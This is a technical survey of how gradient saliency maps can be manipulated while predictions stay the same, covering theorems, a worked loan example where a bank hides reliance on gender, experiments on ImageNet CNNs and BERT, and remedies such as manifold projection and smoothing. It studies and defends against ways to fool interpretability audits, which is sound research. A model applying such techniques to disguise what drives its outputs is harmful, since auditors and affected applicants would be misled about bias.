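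So for any classifier and any target saliency map, another classifier makes the same predictions on S and has a map close to the target. Anders and colleagues rescale the original gradient and the target so that no component exceeds 0.5 in size. The squared error is then at most 1 in each of the d directions along S, where the slope is fixed, and zero in the other directions, so the mean squared error is at most d/D.

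This bound is small when the manifold has few dimensions. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) generated a version of MNIST that lies on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, so d/D is about 0.01. A target map with most components near 0.5 has a mean square of about 0.25, so an error of 0.01 is a close match. The bound means little for a faint target, because a blank map also has an error below 0.01 when the target's mean square is below 0.01. The components in the proof also refer to coordinates that follow the manifold, not to individual pixels.

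The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it. However, Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce a chosen saliency map with only small changes in their outputs.

### A loan classifier with a misleading map

In a simpler case, one can write down the manipulated classifier directly. A bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled from 0 to 1). The original classifier weights gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1, so gender accounts for 90 percent of the gradient map and the discrimination is obvious.

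The bank now adds a third feature, the taxes each applicant pays, which are always 0.4 times income. With a weight of zero on taxes, the weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and nothing has changed. But for every applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes = 0, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without affecting a decision. Adding 1000 times (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights gives

(0.9, 400.1, −1000)

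Women still receive scores 1.8 lower than men with the same income, even though gender now accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the map. Someone who saw only the map could conclude that the bank considers only finances.

Changing the tax feature alone by 0.001, which breaks the tax rule, moves the manipulated classifier's score by 1. Under the rule, a woman with an income of 0.3 pays 0.12 in taxes, and her score of −0.87 corresponds to a 30 percent probability of approval. If she pays 39 percent of her income instead of 40, her score rises by 3 and the probability becomes 89 percent. Real tax records would contain many such cases, so testing the classifier on them would reveal the manipulation.

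A smaller multiple is harder to notice. If the bank uses 10 instead of 1000, the weights are (0.9, 4.1, −10) and gender still falls to 6 percent of the map, and the same deviation in taxes moves the woman's score by only 0.03. The more closely the data follow the rule, the larger the multiple the bank can use without affecting anyone's result.

This freedom can satisfy some saliency penalties but not others. In the example, the weight on gender is 0.9 in every version of the classifier, because men and women occur at every income and the data therefore fix the slope along gender. A penalty on the size of that slope would still detect the reliance on gender, even though a map of relative importance can be distorted. But suppose the bank had marked income as irrelevant. Adding −0.25 times (0, 0.4, −1) gives the weights (0.9, 0, 0.25), so the penalty on income is zero, while the classifier uses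 taxes in place of income and makes the same decisions. Changing income alone now has no effect, so a perturbation test would reveal the problem only if it changed income and taxes together.

### How much of the behavior each construction preserves

| Construction | Where predictions stay the same | Gradients that change | What reveals the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax shift | At every input | Logit gradients | Comparing logits; no test of probabilities can |
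| Ripple | At every input, to within 0.001 in the example | Logit and loss gradients | Comparing the gradient with the response to a longer step |
| Off-manifold slopes | Only on the data manifold | Logit and loss gradients, in directions off the manifold | Inputs off the manifold |

If a network lowers its penalty with a softmax shift, it responds to perturbations of every size as it did before. This is the purest case of satisfying the regularizer superficially, and the ripple comes very close to it. Off-manifold slopes, however, can greatly change the response to a finite perturbation, as they do for the applicant with unusual taxes.

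Researchers often test a saliency map by replacing the pixels it ranks as least relevant and measuring how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that if the output is a logit, a softmax shift can change the test result without changing any prediction. They recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead.

Perturbation tests can show that two classifiers differ off the manifold, but the behavior they measure there may have no bearing on decisions about real data. LIME and SHAP are explanation methods that query a model at altered inputs, many of which resemble no real example. Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminate on real data but appear fair under both methods, because the models behave differently on the artificial queries (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a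 Rashomon Set* (2026) finds that such models also make PGI and PGU misleading. Researchers use these two scores to judge explanations by the model's sensitivity to features. Off-manifold perturbations therefore give good evidence about robustness but weaker evidence about which features a model uses on real inputs.

### Projecting gradients onto the manifold

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of the gradient that the data do not determine. At each input, they project the gradient onto the tangent directions of the manifold, along which the input can change slightly and still look like real data. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same slopes in those directions, so their projected maps are identical.

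In the loan data, one tangent direction changes only gender, and the other changes income and taxes in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Projecting the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) onto these directions gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Projecting the manipulated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) gives the same result, so gender is prominent again.

For images, the tangent directions have to be estimated. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface to each image and its nearest neighbors in the training set. This did not work on CIFAR-10, because an image's nearest neighbors are not slight variations of it. They instead trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction changes most as the code changes. The computation took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expected ImageNet to be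 difficult and require a lot of computation. The projected maps proved much harder to manipulate, even when they trained networks specifically to manipulate them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives a similar remedy for LIME and SHAP, which is to restrict their queries to the data manifold.

Besides requiring extra computation, projection hides real sensitivity, because a network can respond strongly to small changes that take an image off the manifold, and an attacker can use those changes. A regularizer that acted only on projected gradients would not reduce that sensitivity. Projection also does not protect against a softmax shift or a ripple, since either can vary along the manifold.

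Projection can even remove the feature that a classifier relies on. Bordt and colleagues construct data along a curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate half the time and perpendicular to it otherwise. Their classifier makes no errors and uses only the first coordinate. Where the curve is perpendicular to that coordinate, the gradient has no component along the curve, so the projected map is blank for about half the data.

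Projection can also make a map look more convincing than it should. Bordt and colleagues found that even a random vector, which has nothing to do with the network, looks structured after projection. They therefore treat agreement with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### What ordinary training does with the undetermined slopes

A network's off-manifold slopes can be arbitrary even if nobody has manipulated it. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows this for linear regression. Each gradient descent step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its initial value. In the loan example, training would never change the weights along (0, 0.4, −1).

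Adding noise to the inputs lets training reduce these slopes, but He and colleagues find that noise a tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many examples to control the slope equally well. Larger noise can reduce accuracy on the data themselves.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer, where training changes only the first layer of weights. If half of the hidden units are active at an input and half of the input directions are perpendicular to the data, the perpendicular part of the gradient very likely has a length of at least 0.35. Under further conditions, a small perturbation in those directions changes the predicted class. Starting from smaller weights or adding weight decay reduces this sensitivity. The proofs assume that the data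 lie in a linear subspace, so they apply to images only by analogy.

Measurements on images suggest that the gradient's direction is partly structured and partly due to chance. On their version of MNIST, Bordt and colleagues projected the logit gradients of an ordinary network onto the known data manifold. The projected part averaged 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. The squared lengths of the projected part and the remainder add up to the gradient's squared length, so at a share of 0.31, about 90 percent of the squared length lies in directions that the network's behavior on the data does not fix. Adversarial training raised the average share to 0.68.

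### Why saliency maps still look meaningful

If predictions constrain gradients so little, it is surprising that the saliency maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this objection to their own result and suggest an answer based on probability densities. A logit can be split into two parts:

fᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The predictions determine the first part, and a softmax shift changes only the second. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpret the second part as the logarithm, up to a constant, of the probability density the network assigns to the input. Adding g to every score multiplies this density by exp(g).

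For confident predictions, nearly all of the logit gradient comes from the density part. At (3, 2), the two-feature classifier's logit gradient is (2, −0.5), and the class probability contributes about (0.013, −0.003) of that. A saliency map made from logits can therefore depend mostly on the density part, which does not affect the prediction.

Grathwohl and colleagues showed that training can shape this part separately. They trained a network both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to model their density. It reached 92.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.6 percent for a similar network trained only to classify, and could also generate images.

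Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look meaningful when the density implied by the logits resembles the true density of images in each class. The gradient then points towards changes that would make the image more typical of its class. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with score matching, a training term that brings the gradient of the implied density closer to that of the data, and with a reversed version that drives the two apart. The reversed version lowered accuracy only from 78.01 to 74.87 percent, but its gradients were the noisiest of all. When they generated images from the networks, a separate classifier recognized the intended class in 16.40 percent of the images from the network trained with the reversed term, compared with 72.75 percent for the one trained with score matching.

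They also used each network's gradients to find the pixels that mattered least to the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched network, and of one trained with a gradient-norm penalty, identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A saliency map is evidently useful partly because it contains information about images in general, which does not have to come from the network the map is meant to explain.

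The hypothesis does not fully explain ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret found that their ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implied density matched the data poorly. They also leave open why ordinary training should produce any match, though they mention that stochastic gradient descent may favor small gradients.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random perturbations, gradients lie close to the manifold exactly when the network responds less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with little or no regularization responded more to changes off the manifold. Strengthening a gradient-norm penalty first reduced this response and left the response along the manifold about the same. Only a very strong penalty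 reduced both, and accuracy then fell steeply.

The difference arises because a classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing that response raises its loss, while reducing the off-manifold response does not raise its loss on the data. Srinivas and colleagues measured the responses with perturbations of a fixed size, so the reductions they found were in the networks' real sensitivity and not only in the slopes at the data points. The networks' gradients most resembled those of a separate image-generating model at intermediate penalty strengths.

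This favorable use of the freedom depends on the penalty covering every direction. A saliency penalty on a few marked features does not constrain the gradients for the other features, so training can also satisfy it by moving the dependence to correlated features, as the loan classifier did with income and taxes.

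## Experiments that gave trained networks a chosen saliency map

In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested whether they could change a trained network's saliency map without changing its predictions. They usually trained the network on an objective with two terms, one that preserved the predictions and one that pulled the map towards a target unrelated to how the network decides. The second term has the form of a saliency penalty. If training can lower it while the network keeps using the same features, a low saliency penalty does not prove that a network has stopped using the features people marked as irrelevant.

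### Moving heat maps to the border of the image

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, started from three classifiers already trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They trained each one further on

L(x, y) + λ‖s(x) − m‖²/d

where L is the cross-entropy loss, s(x) is a saliency map with d entries, and m is a target map equal to 1 in a chosen region, such as the border of the image, and 0 elsewhere. In other versions they lowered the saliency of the pixels that the original network ranked highest, moved the map's center of mass, or swapped the maps for two classes.

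Most of the maps came from a late layer of the network. The experiments used Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. A map counted as moved when its distance from the target fell below an empirically chosen threshold. Training moved the Grad-CAM map to the border on 89.2 percent of 10,000 validation images for VGG19, 97.3 percent for ResNet50 and 81.8 percent for DenseNet121. For DenseNet121, it moved the LRP map on only 26.6 percent of images. In composite images that contained both an African elephant and a fire truck, training swapped the maps for the two classes on about 95 percent of images for VGG19 with LRP and on none for DenseNet121.

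Some manipulations carried over to other explanation methods. When ResNet50 was trained to put its LRP map on the border, its plain-gradient map at the same layer also moved there on 81.1 percent of images. Training it to change its Grad-CAM map did not have this effect on its plain gradients.

Giving the 24 networks new saliency maps lowered their ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, with an average of 1.6. The largest drop was in a ResNet50, from 76.1 to 73.0 percent.

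Heo and colleagues tested whether a manipulated network still relied on the same pixels as the original, since similar accuracy does not prove this. The manipulated network was a DenseNet121 in which they had lowered the Grad-CAM saliency of the highest-ranked pixels. They altered the pixels of 10,000 images in order of importance and measured how much each network's predictions changed. When the order came from the original network's map, the two networks' predictions changed almost identically. When it came from the manipulated network's map, both networks' predictions changed less than when pixels were altered in random order.

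The manipulated DenseNet121 therefore still depended on the pixels that were important to the original network, although its own map ranked them low. It shows that a network of practical size can satisfy a saliency penalty superficially. But the test covered only one of the 24 networks, and it used Grad-CAM rather than input gradients.

A smaller experiment shows why such a test is necessary. An income classifier's LRP map gave high importance to race and sex. Heo and colleagues trained the classifier to bring the map towards zero on those two features, with essentially no loss of accuracy, and they describe the result as a disguised bias. But a developer who sincerely wanted the classifier to ignore race and sex could have used the same objective, and the other features might have been enough to maintain accuracy. The map and the accuracy would look the same in both cases, so telling them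 apart would require changing race and sex in the inputs and comparing the predictions.

### A false Grad-CAM map by direct editing

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed Grad-CAM maps without any training. Grad-CAM sums the channels of a late layer, each a small image, weighting each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. The researchers added a channel to VGG-16 with the same large value at every position for every input, and gave it large weights into the next layer. If the value and the weight are both 100, each position adds 10,000 to a unit in the next layer. They lowered that unit's bias by the total added, so its output did not change.

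The class scores still have a large slope with respect to the new channel, so the channel dominates the Grad-CAM map. When the channel was filled with a smiley, the map showed a smiley for every image. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.59 percent before and after the edit, and Viering and colleagues attribute the tiny differences in scores to rounding.

The edit produces a false late-layer map but leaves the input gradients unchanged, because the smiley channel does not depend on the image. Results for Grad-CAM therefore do not automatically apply to penalties on input gradients.

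### Input gradients in the shape of a number

Anders and colleagues manipulated the input gradients themselves. For each training image, their loss was

‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ‖∇g̃(x) − h‖²

where g is the original network, g̃ is the manipulated one and h is a target map in the shape of the number 42. The first term compares the new outputs with those of the original network instead of with the correct labels, so it also preserves the original's mistakes and its degree of confidence. They used VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and networks with four layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

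On test images, the structural similarity between the new maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The two networks' outputs were close but not identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the mean squared error between their class probabilities was about 0.001. With ten classes, moving 7 percentage points of probability from one class to another on every image would produce about that mean squared error.

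These checks used unaltered images, so they do not establish that the networks' responses to finite perturbations stayed the same. New slopes off the data manifold can change those responses. The experiment shows that a gradient map can misrepresent what drives a network's predictions on real images. This is a weaker result than showing that a network can satisfy a gradient regularizer without changing its responses to perturbations of a given size.

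### A small network that dominated BERT's gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, worked with BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They left the fine-tuned model's weights alone and added the outputs of a much smaller network to its outputs:

f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x)

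They trained the small network g to have large gradients at chosen words and to give every class about the same probability, so that it would hardly affect the prediction. A network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding. To compute a word's saliency, they took the absolute value of the dot product between its embedding and the loss gradient with respect to that embedding, then divided it by the sum of these values over all words.

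The table shows how often the first word of the text had the highest saliency. In the inference task, a model decides how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients sums them along a path from a blank baseline to the input.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
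|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original BERT | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Sentiment, small network added | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Sentiment, small network added to a BERT trained for small gradients | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |
| Inference, original BERT | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Inference, small network added | 98.3% | 97.1% | 2.5% |
| Inference, small network added to a BERT trained for small gradients | 99.4% | 98.2% | 5.6% |

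The combined networks generally behaved much like the originals. Their predictions matched the originals' on 99 percent of the sentiment examples and 98 percent of the inference examples, and sentiment accuracy went from 92.7 to 92.8 percent. Question answering was harder to manipulate, and the first word had the highest saliency in 49.0 percent of cases, up from 0.5 percent. When Wang and colleagues directed the gradients to stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") instead, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0 to 73.4 percent.

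They also tested a classifier that read biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or a physician. They had left most female surgeons and male physicians out of the training data, so the classifier had learned to use gender. After they added a small network trained on a different task, the average saliency of gender pronouns fell from 0.017 to 0.006. Measured with integrated gradients, it hardly changed, from 0.021 to 0.023.

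The added network also weakened HotFlip, an attack that tries to change a prediction by replacing words it chooses using gradients. Against the original sentiment classifier, one replacement was enough in 31.7 percent of examples. With the network added, 31.4 percent needed two, because the attack typically used its first replacement on the first word. When the gradients pointed to stop words instead, the attack replaced those first and needed many more steps. This is gradient masking in text, because replacing the right words could still change the prediction.

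### Why integrated gradients barely moved

For feature j, the integrated gradient is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where x′ is the baseline. As *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains, the method has a property called completeness: the values for all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

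The small network's class scores are almost equal for every text. If they are also almost equal at the baseline, then by completeness its contributions to the difference between the scores add up to nearly zero. Nearly all of its gradient falls on the first word, so that word's contribution must be close to zero. This can happen even though the slopes along the path are steep, because the rises and falls cancel.

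Suppose BERT's score is 2x₂ and the small network adds 0.01 sin(1000x₁). The slope along x₁ can reach 10, five times the slope along x₂, so a gradient map can rank x₁ first. With a baseline of zero and both features at 1, the integrated gradient of x₂ is 2, and that of x₁ is at most 0.01.

Wang and colleagues give a different reason, that networks with equal outputs on all inputs must have equal integrated gradients. The same is true of ordinary gradients. The methods differ when outputs are only nearly equal, as they are here.

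SmoothGrad also adds up gradients at several points, but its map changed almost as much as the plain gradient's. Its noisy copies stay near the input, and the small network's gradients were presumably still largest for the first word throughout that region. In VGG19, however, Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to manipulate. Its maps looked convincingly false only after top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) had fallen by about 10 percentage points.

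### Why they moved when BERT already had small gradients

For the third and sixth rows of the table, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the product of each word's embedding and its loss gradient, to keep BERT's gradients from outweighing those of the small network. After they added the small network, sentiment accuracy was still 92.4 percent, but integrated gradients now ranked the first word highest in 47.8 percent of cases.

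A word's saliency is its share of the total, so shrinking BERT's contribution was enough to increase the small network's influence on it. In the example, if training scales BERT's score down from 2x₂ to 0.02x₂, the predicted class stays the same but the integrated gradient of x₂ falls to 0.02. The small network's contribution of up to 0.01 can then make up a third of the total.

Completeness limits this shrinkage, because BERT's contributions must add up to the difference between its output and the baseline output. They can shrink only if that difference shrinks too, as in the example, or if large positive and negative contributions both shrink. Either could have happened in the sentiment classifier. On the inference task the figure rose only to 5.6 percent, so a gradient penalty does not always have this effect.

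The sentiment result is still a concern for anyone who uses a gradient penalty to make explanations more trustworthy. The penalty made it easier for a component with almost no influence on the predictions to dominate the saliency map, even under the method that had previously resisted this.

Integrated gradients can also fail without such a penalty. In experiments by Anders and colleagues, a single manipulated network produced saliency maps showing the number 42 under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not their distribution across pixels. The path from a baseline to a photograph also passes through unnatural images, where the training objective did not constrain the network's outputs.

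### Changing the image instead of the network

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the network's weights fixed and looked for a small change to the image that would give it a chosen map. They used the map of one ImageNet image, such as a cat, as the target and altered another image, such as a dog, over a few thousand steps of gradient descent. Their loss penalized distance from the target map and change in the network's output. They did this with 100 images on VGG-16 for each of six explanation methods. The maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

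Even in a ReLU network that nobody has manipulated, two almost identical images can have the same output but unrelated saliency maps, because the gradient jumps where one linear piece of the network meets the next.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Consider all inputs with the same output as the original image. They form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient's direction can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and q on the surface

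‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| D(p, q) ≤ βC D(p, q)

Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the region, D is the distance between the points measured along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The bound applies to networks that use the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, a smooth version of the ReLU that becomes sharper as β grows. It also requires the gradient's length to stay above some minimum. On a strongly curved surface, D can be much larger than the straight-line distance, which is another reason similar images can have different maps.

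As a remedy, the bound suggests replacing each ReLU with a softplus of low β when computing the map. When a unit's input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. Lowering β to around 1 recovered the original maps of the manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful.

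For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this smoothing is equivalent to averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise, much as SmoothGrad does. The smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the predictions still come from the ReLU network, so the map describes a smoothed version of the network that produced them.

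Random noise can also disturb a map, without a deliberate search. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), noise that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only mildly made the maps considerably less similar to the originals. The paper tries to reduce curvature during training with weight decay, softplus activations and a penalty on second derivatives. Combining all three gave the most stable maps. Like other curvature penalties, the second-derivative penalty acts only at the training images, so it does not guarantee stable maps between them.

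### A perturbation-based method on manipulated networks

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, tested whether an explanation based on finite changes would survive manipulation of the network. Their method, DiET, searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output nearly the same when a uniform color replaces all the others. It alternates this search with fine-tuning, which makes the network less sensitive to the replacement while keeping its outputs on full images close to the original ones.

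They followed the recipe of Heo and colleagues to train ResNet18 classifiers whose input gradients highlighted the top left corner of every image. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. They had built the datasets so that they knew which pixels mattered. One contained digits among distracting marks, and the other contained chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise added to every healthy case. When they put the patch on the pneumonia cases instead, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero, which showed that it relied entirely on the patch.

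The table gives the overlap between the pixels each method highlighted and the pixels that mattered, where 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad combines input gradients with gradients from inside the network.

| Method | Digits, ordinary | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
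| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

DiET's overlap was stable on the digits. On the X-rays it fell by almost a quarter but was still far higher than that of the other methods. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM had nearly failed on the X-rays before any manipulation, so their overlap could not fall much further. FullGrad lost little on the digits, but on the X-rays it highlighted much of the patch for the ordinary network and almost none of it for the manipulated one.

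DiET fine-tunes the network, so it explains an altered copy. The copies agreed with the manipulated networks on at least 97 percent of predictions, but the fine-tuning may have undone part of the manipulation or made the copies rely more on the selected pixels. The result supports explanations based on finite changes, though it doesn't show that DiET recovers exactly what the manipulated network was using.

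### Larger and more recent models

Recent experiments have mostly changed the input, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeats the targeted manipulation on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with VGG16, and *eXIAA* (2025) attacks saliency maps and integrated gradients in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked the heat maps of three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These maps show how similar each image patch is to a piece of text, so they do not use input gradients. Small changes to ImageNet images moved the class probabilities by at most 0.004, while the overlap between the highest-ranked patches before and after the attack fell to between 0.45 and 0.55. On Flickr30k photographs, the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87, so many of those maps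 changed little.

None of these studies alters a model's weights. They add evidence that maps are also fragile in newer architectures, but they do not repeat the BERT experiment on a modern large language model.

### Existence and tendency

The experiments with altered weights show that a classifier of practical size can make nearly the same predictions as an ordinary network but have a false saliency map. Gradient descent can find such a classifier when the objective rewards the false map. An auditor therefore cannot treat a gradient map as proof of fairness when the developer has a motive to mislead. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe their work as a worst-case stress test.

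These experiments cannot show whether ordinary training with a gradient regularizer tends to produce such networks, because their designs favored the false map. Anders and colleagues penalized every change in the outputs on the training images. Wang and colleagues never updated BERT while training the small network. Heo and colleagues moved the maps to the border, but the network could hardly rely on the border, since most objects cannot be recognized from it. A false map was the only way to do well on both parts of the objective.

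When a regularizer is used in good faith, the network can usually lower the penalty by changing its behavior. If the penalty is on an X-ray's hospital tag, the network can ignore the tag, or it can keep using the tag and flatten its gradient at the training images. The result depends on which solution is easier for training to reach, and an experiment that prevents the network from ignoring the tag does not measure this.

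Training a network to produce a false saliency map may reduce its accuracy. Heo and colleagues' networks lost some accuracy, and Wang and colleagues added a separate network partly because training a language model's gradients directly had noticeably lowered accuracy in preliminary experiments. Neither group compared this loss with what the network would lose if it stopped using the feature. Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM has proved useful for normally trained networks.

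Vision transformers can produce inverted maps, which score the background above the object, without being trained to do so. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied a different kind of map, made by applying the final classification step to each patch of an image separately. It measured how often the patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than those in the background. The rate was 98.4 percent for a standard ViT-B/16, 6.4 percent for one trained with a different optimization method, and 1.4 percent for another transformer, DeiT-S/16, although all the models were accurate. In controlled experiments, the task and the data changed how likely a training run was to end with one kind of map or the other.

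*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, so ordinary training evidently does not guarantee a faithful map. These models were trained without a saliency penalty, so their results can't be used to estimate how often networks trained with one produce unfaithful maps. Measuring that requires training many networks with the penalty, leaving their predictions free to change, and then altering the marked features by a finite amount.

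## Teaching a network to ignore marked features through its saliency map

One can test a saliency penalty used in good faith by changing the marked features in the test data and measuring accuracy. The penalty usually helps on this test, but often much less than one would expect from the saliency map.

The first results were encouraging. Ross describes Decoy-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which each image has a small gray square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 percent accuracy in training and 55 percent on the test. Penalizing the square's saliency during training raised test accuracy to about 96 percent, the same as on plain MNIST. In a second dataset, flower measurements included with the tumor data revealed each tumor's class. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered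 an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 81 percent but hardly affected a network trained with the penalty.

Both tests change the marked features greatly, so the penalty had really changed the networks' behavior. But only 16 of 784 pixels were marked in the first case and 4 of 34 measurements in the second.

### A boundary that is vertical only at the data

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), by Heo and colleagues, examines when this approach fails. It is a separate paper from the 2019 experiments that moved heat maps to the border. It begins with a classification task with two features, the second of which is irrelevant. A classifier that ignores the irrelevant feature has vertical decision boundaries when that feature is plotted on the vertical axis.

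Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on this task with a penalty on the slope along the irrelevant feature. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at the height of every training point but curved in between, so changing the irrelevant feature could still change the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also trained a network to classify correctly over a range of values of the irrelevant feature, and its boundaries were nearly vertical even without weight decay.

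A score of the form x₁ − h(x₂) has such a boundary if h is a staircase that is flat at the training values of x₂.

### Theorem 1: zero slope at the data is not enough

The first theorem concerns regression with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are correlated. In this case the correlation between two inputs is

k(x, x̃) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)²/θᵢ²)

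where the length scale θᵢ sets how far the function stays similar along feature i. Each 1/θᵢ² has a Gamma prior with mean α/β, so a small α/β means that the function is expected to be very smooth. The saliency penalty enters as extra data: at every training point, the slope along x₂ is exactly zero. The theorem states that the fitted function f nevertheless satisfies

f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x) ≥ (2δα/β) Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

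where δ is the change in x₂ and Θ stands for a quantity proportional to the expression in brackets, up to constants. Heo and colleagues conclude that the penalty protects against changes in x₂ only if α/β is very small.

The bound does not hold as printed. If every training output is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so the left side is zero. The inequality is then false if the constant hidden in Θ is positive, and if the constant is negative, the inequality does not rule out a function that never changes. The proof also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance from x to every training point, which excludes perturbations of the training examples themselves, the ones that matter most here.

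The conclusion is still reasonable, as a single training example shows. Suppose that the output is 1 at x₂ = 0 and the slope there is zero. With x₁ held fixed, the fitted function is

f(x₂) = exp(−x₂²/(2θ₂²))

Moving x₂ by 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.61 when the length scale is 1, but only to 0.995 when it is 10. On average over the prior, a small move in x₂ changes the output by about (α/β)x₂²/2, which is proportional to α/β, as the theorem suggests.

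Heo and colleagues argue that deep networks have no separate length scale for each feature, so we can't assign a long one to the irrelevant feature alone. Weight decay smooths the network's response to all features, including the ones it needs.

They give a related result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the slopes along the irrelevant features are zero at the data, a change of length ‖Δx‖ in those features changes the output by an amount on the order of (‖β‖² + ‖w‖²)‖Δx‖, where β and w are now the weights of the two layers. The argument supports this only as an upper limit, which holds for any such network, with or without the penalty. Small weights are therefore enough to keep the response small, but the argument doesn't show that they are necessary.

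### Theorem 2: what robust training adds

The second theorem covers training on perturbed copies of the examples, in which only the marked features change. It depends on a number C, called coverage. For each possible input, take the distance along x₂ to the nearest input where the loss is below a small threshold φ. C is the largest of these distances, so a low C means that training has kept the loss low over nearly the whole range of x₂. The theorem states

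|f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x)| ≤ 2C(α/β) δₘₐₓ fₘₐₓ

where δₘₐₓ is the largest change in x₂ and fₘₐₓ the largest output. Smoothness still helps, but better coverage can now lower the bound without it. The theorem assumes good coverage and does not prove that any training method provides it.

This bound has problems too. The appendix omits the factor of 2 when it restates the theorem, and the proof defines δₘₐₓ differently, as the largest distance from any input to its nearest training point. If C is zero, the bound allows no change, although a loss below φ still allows small differences.

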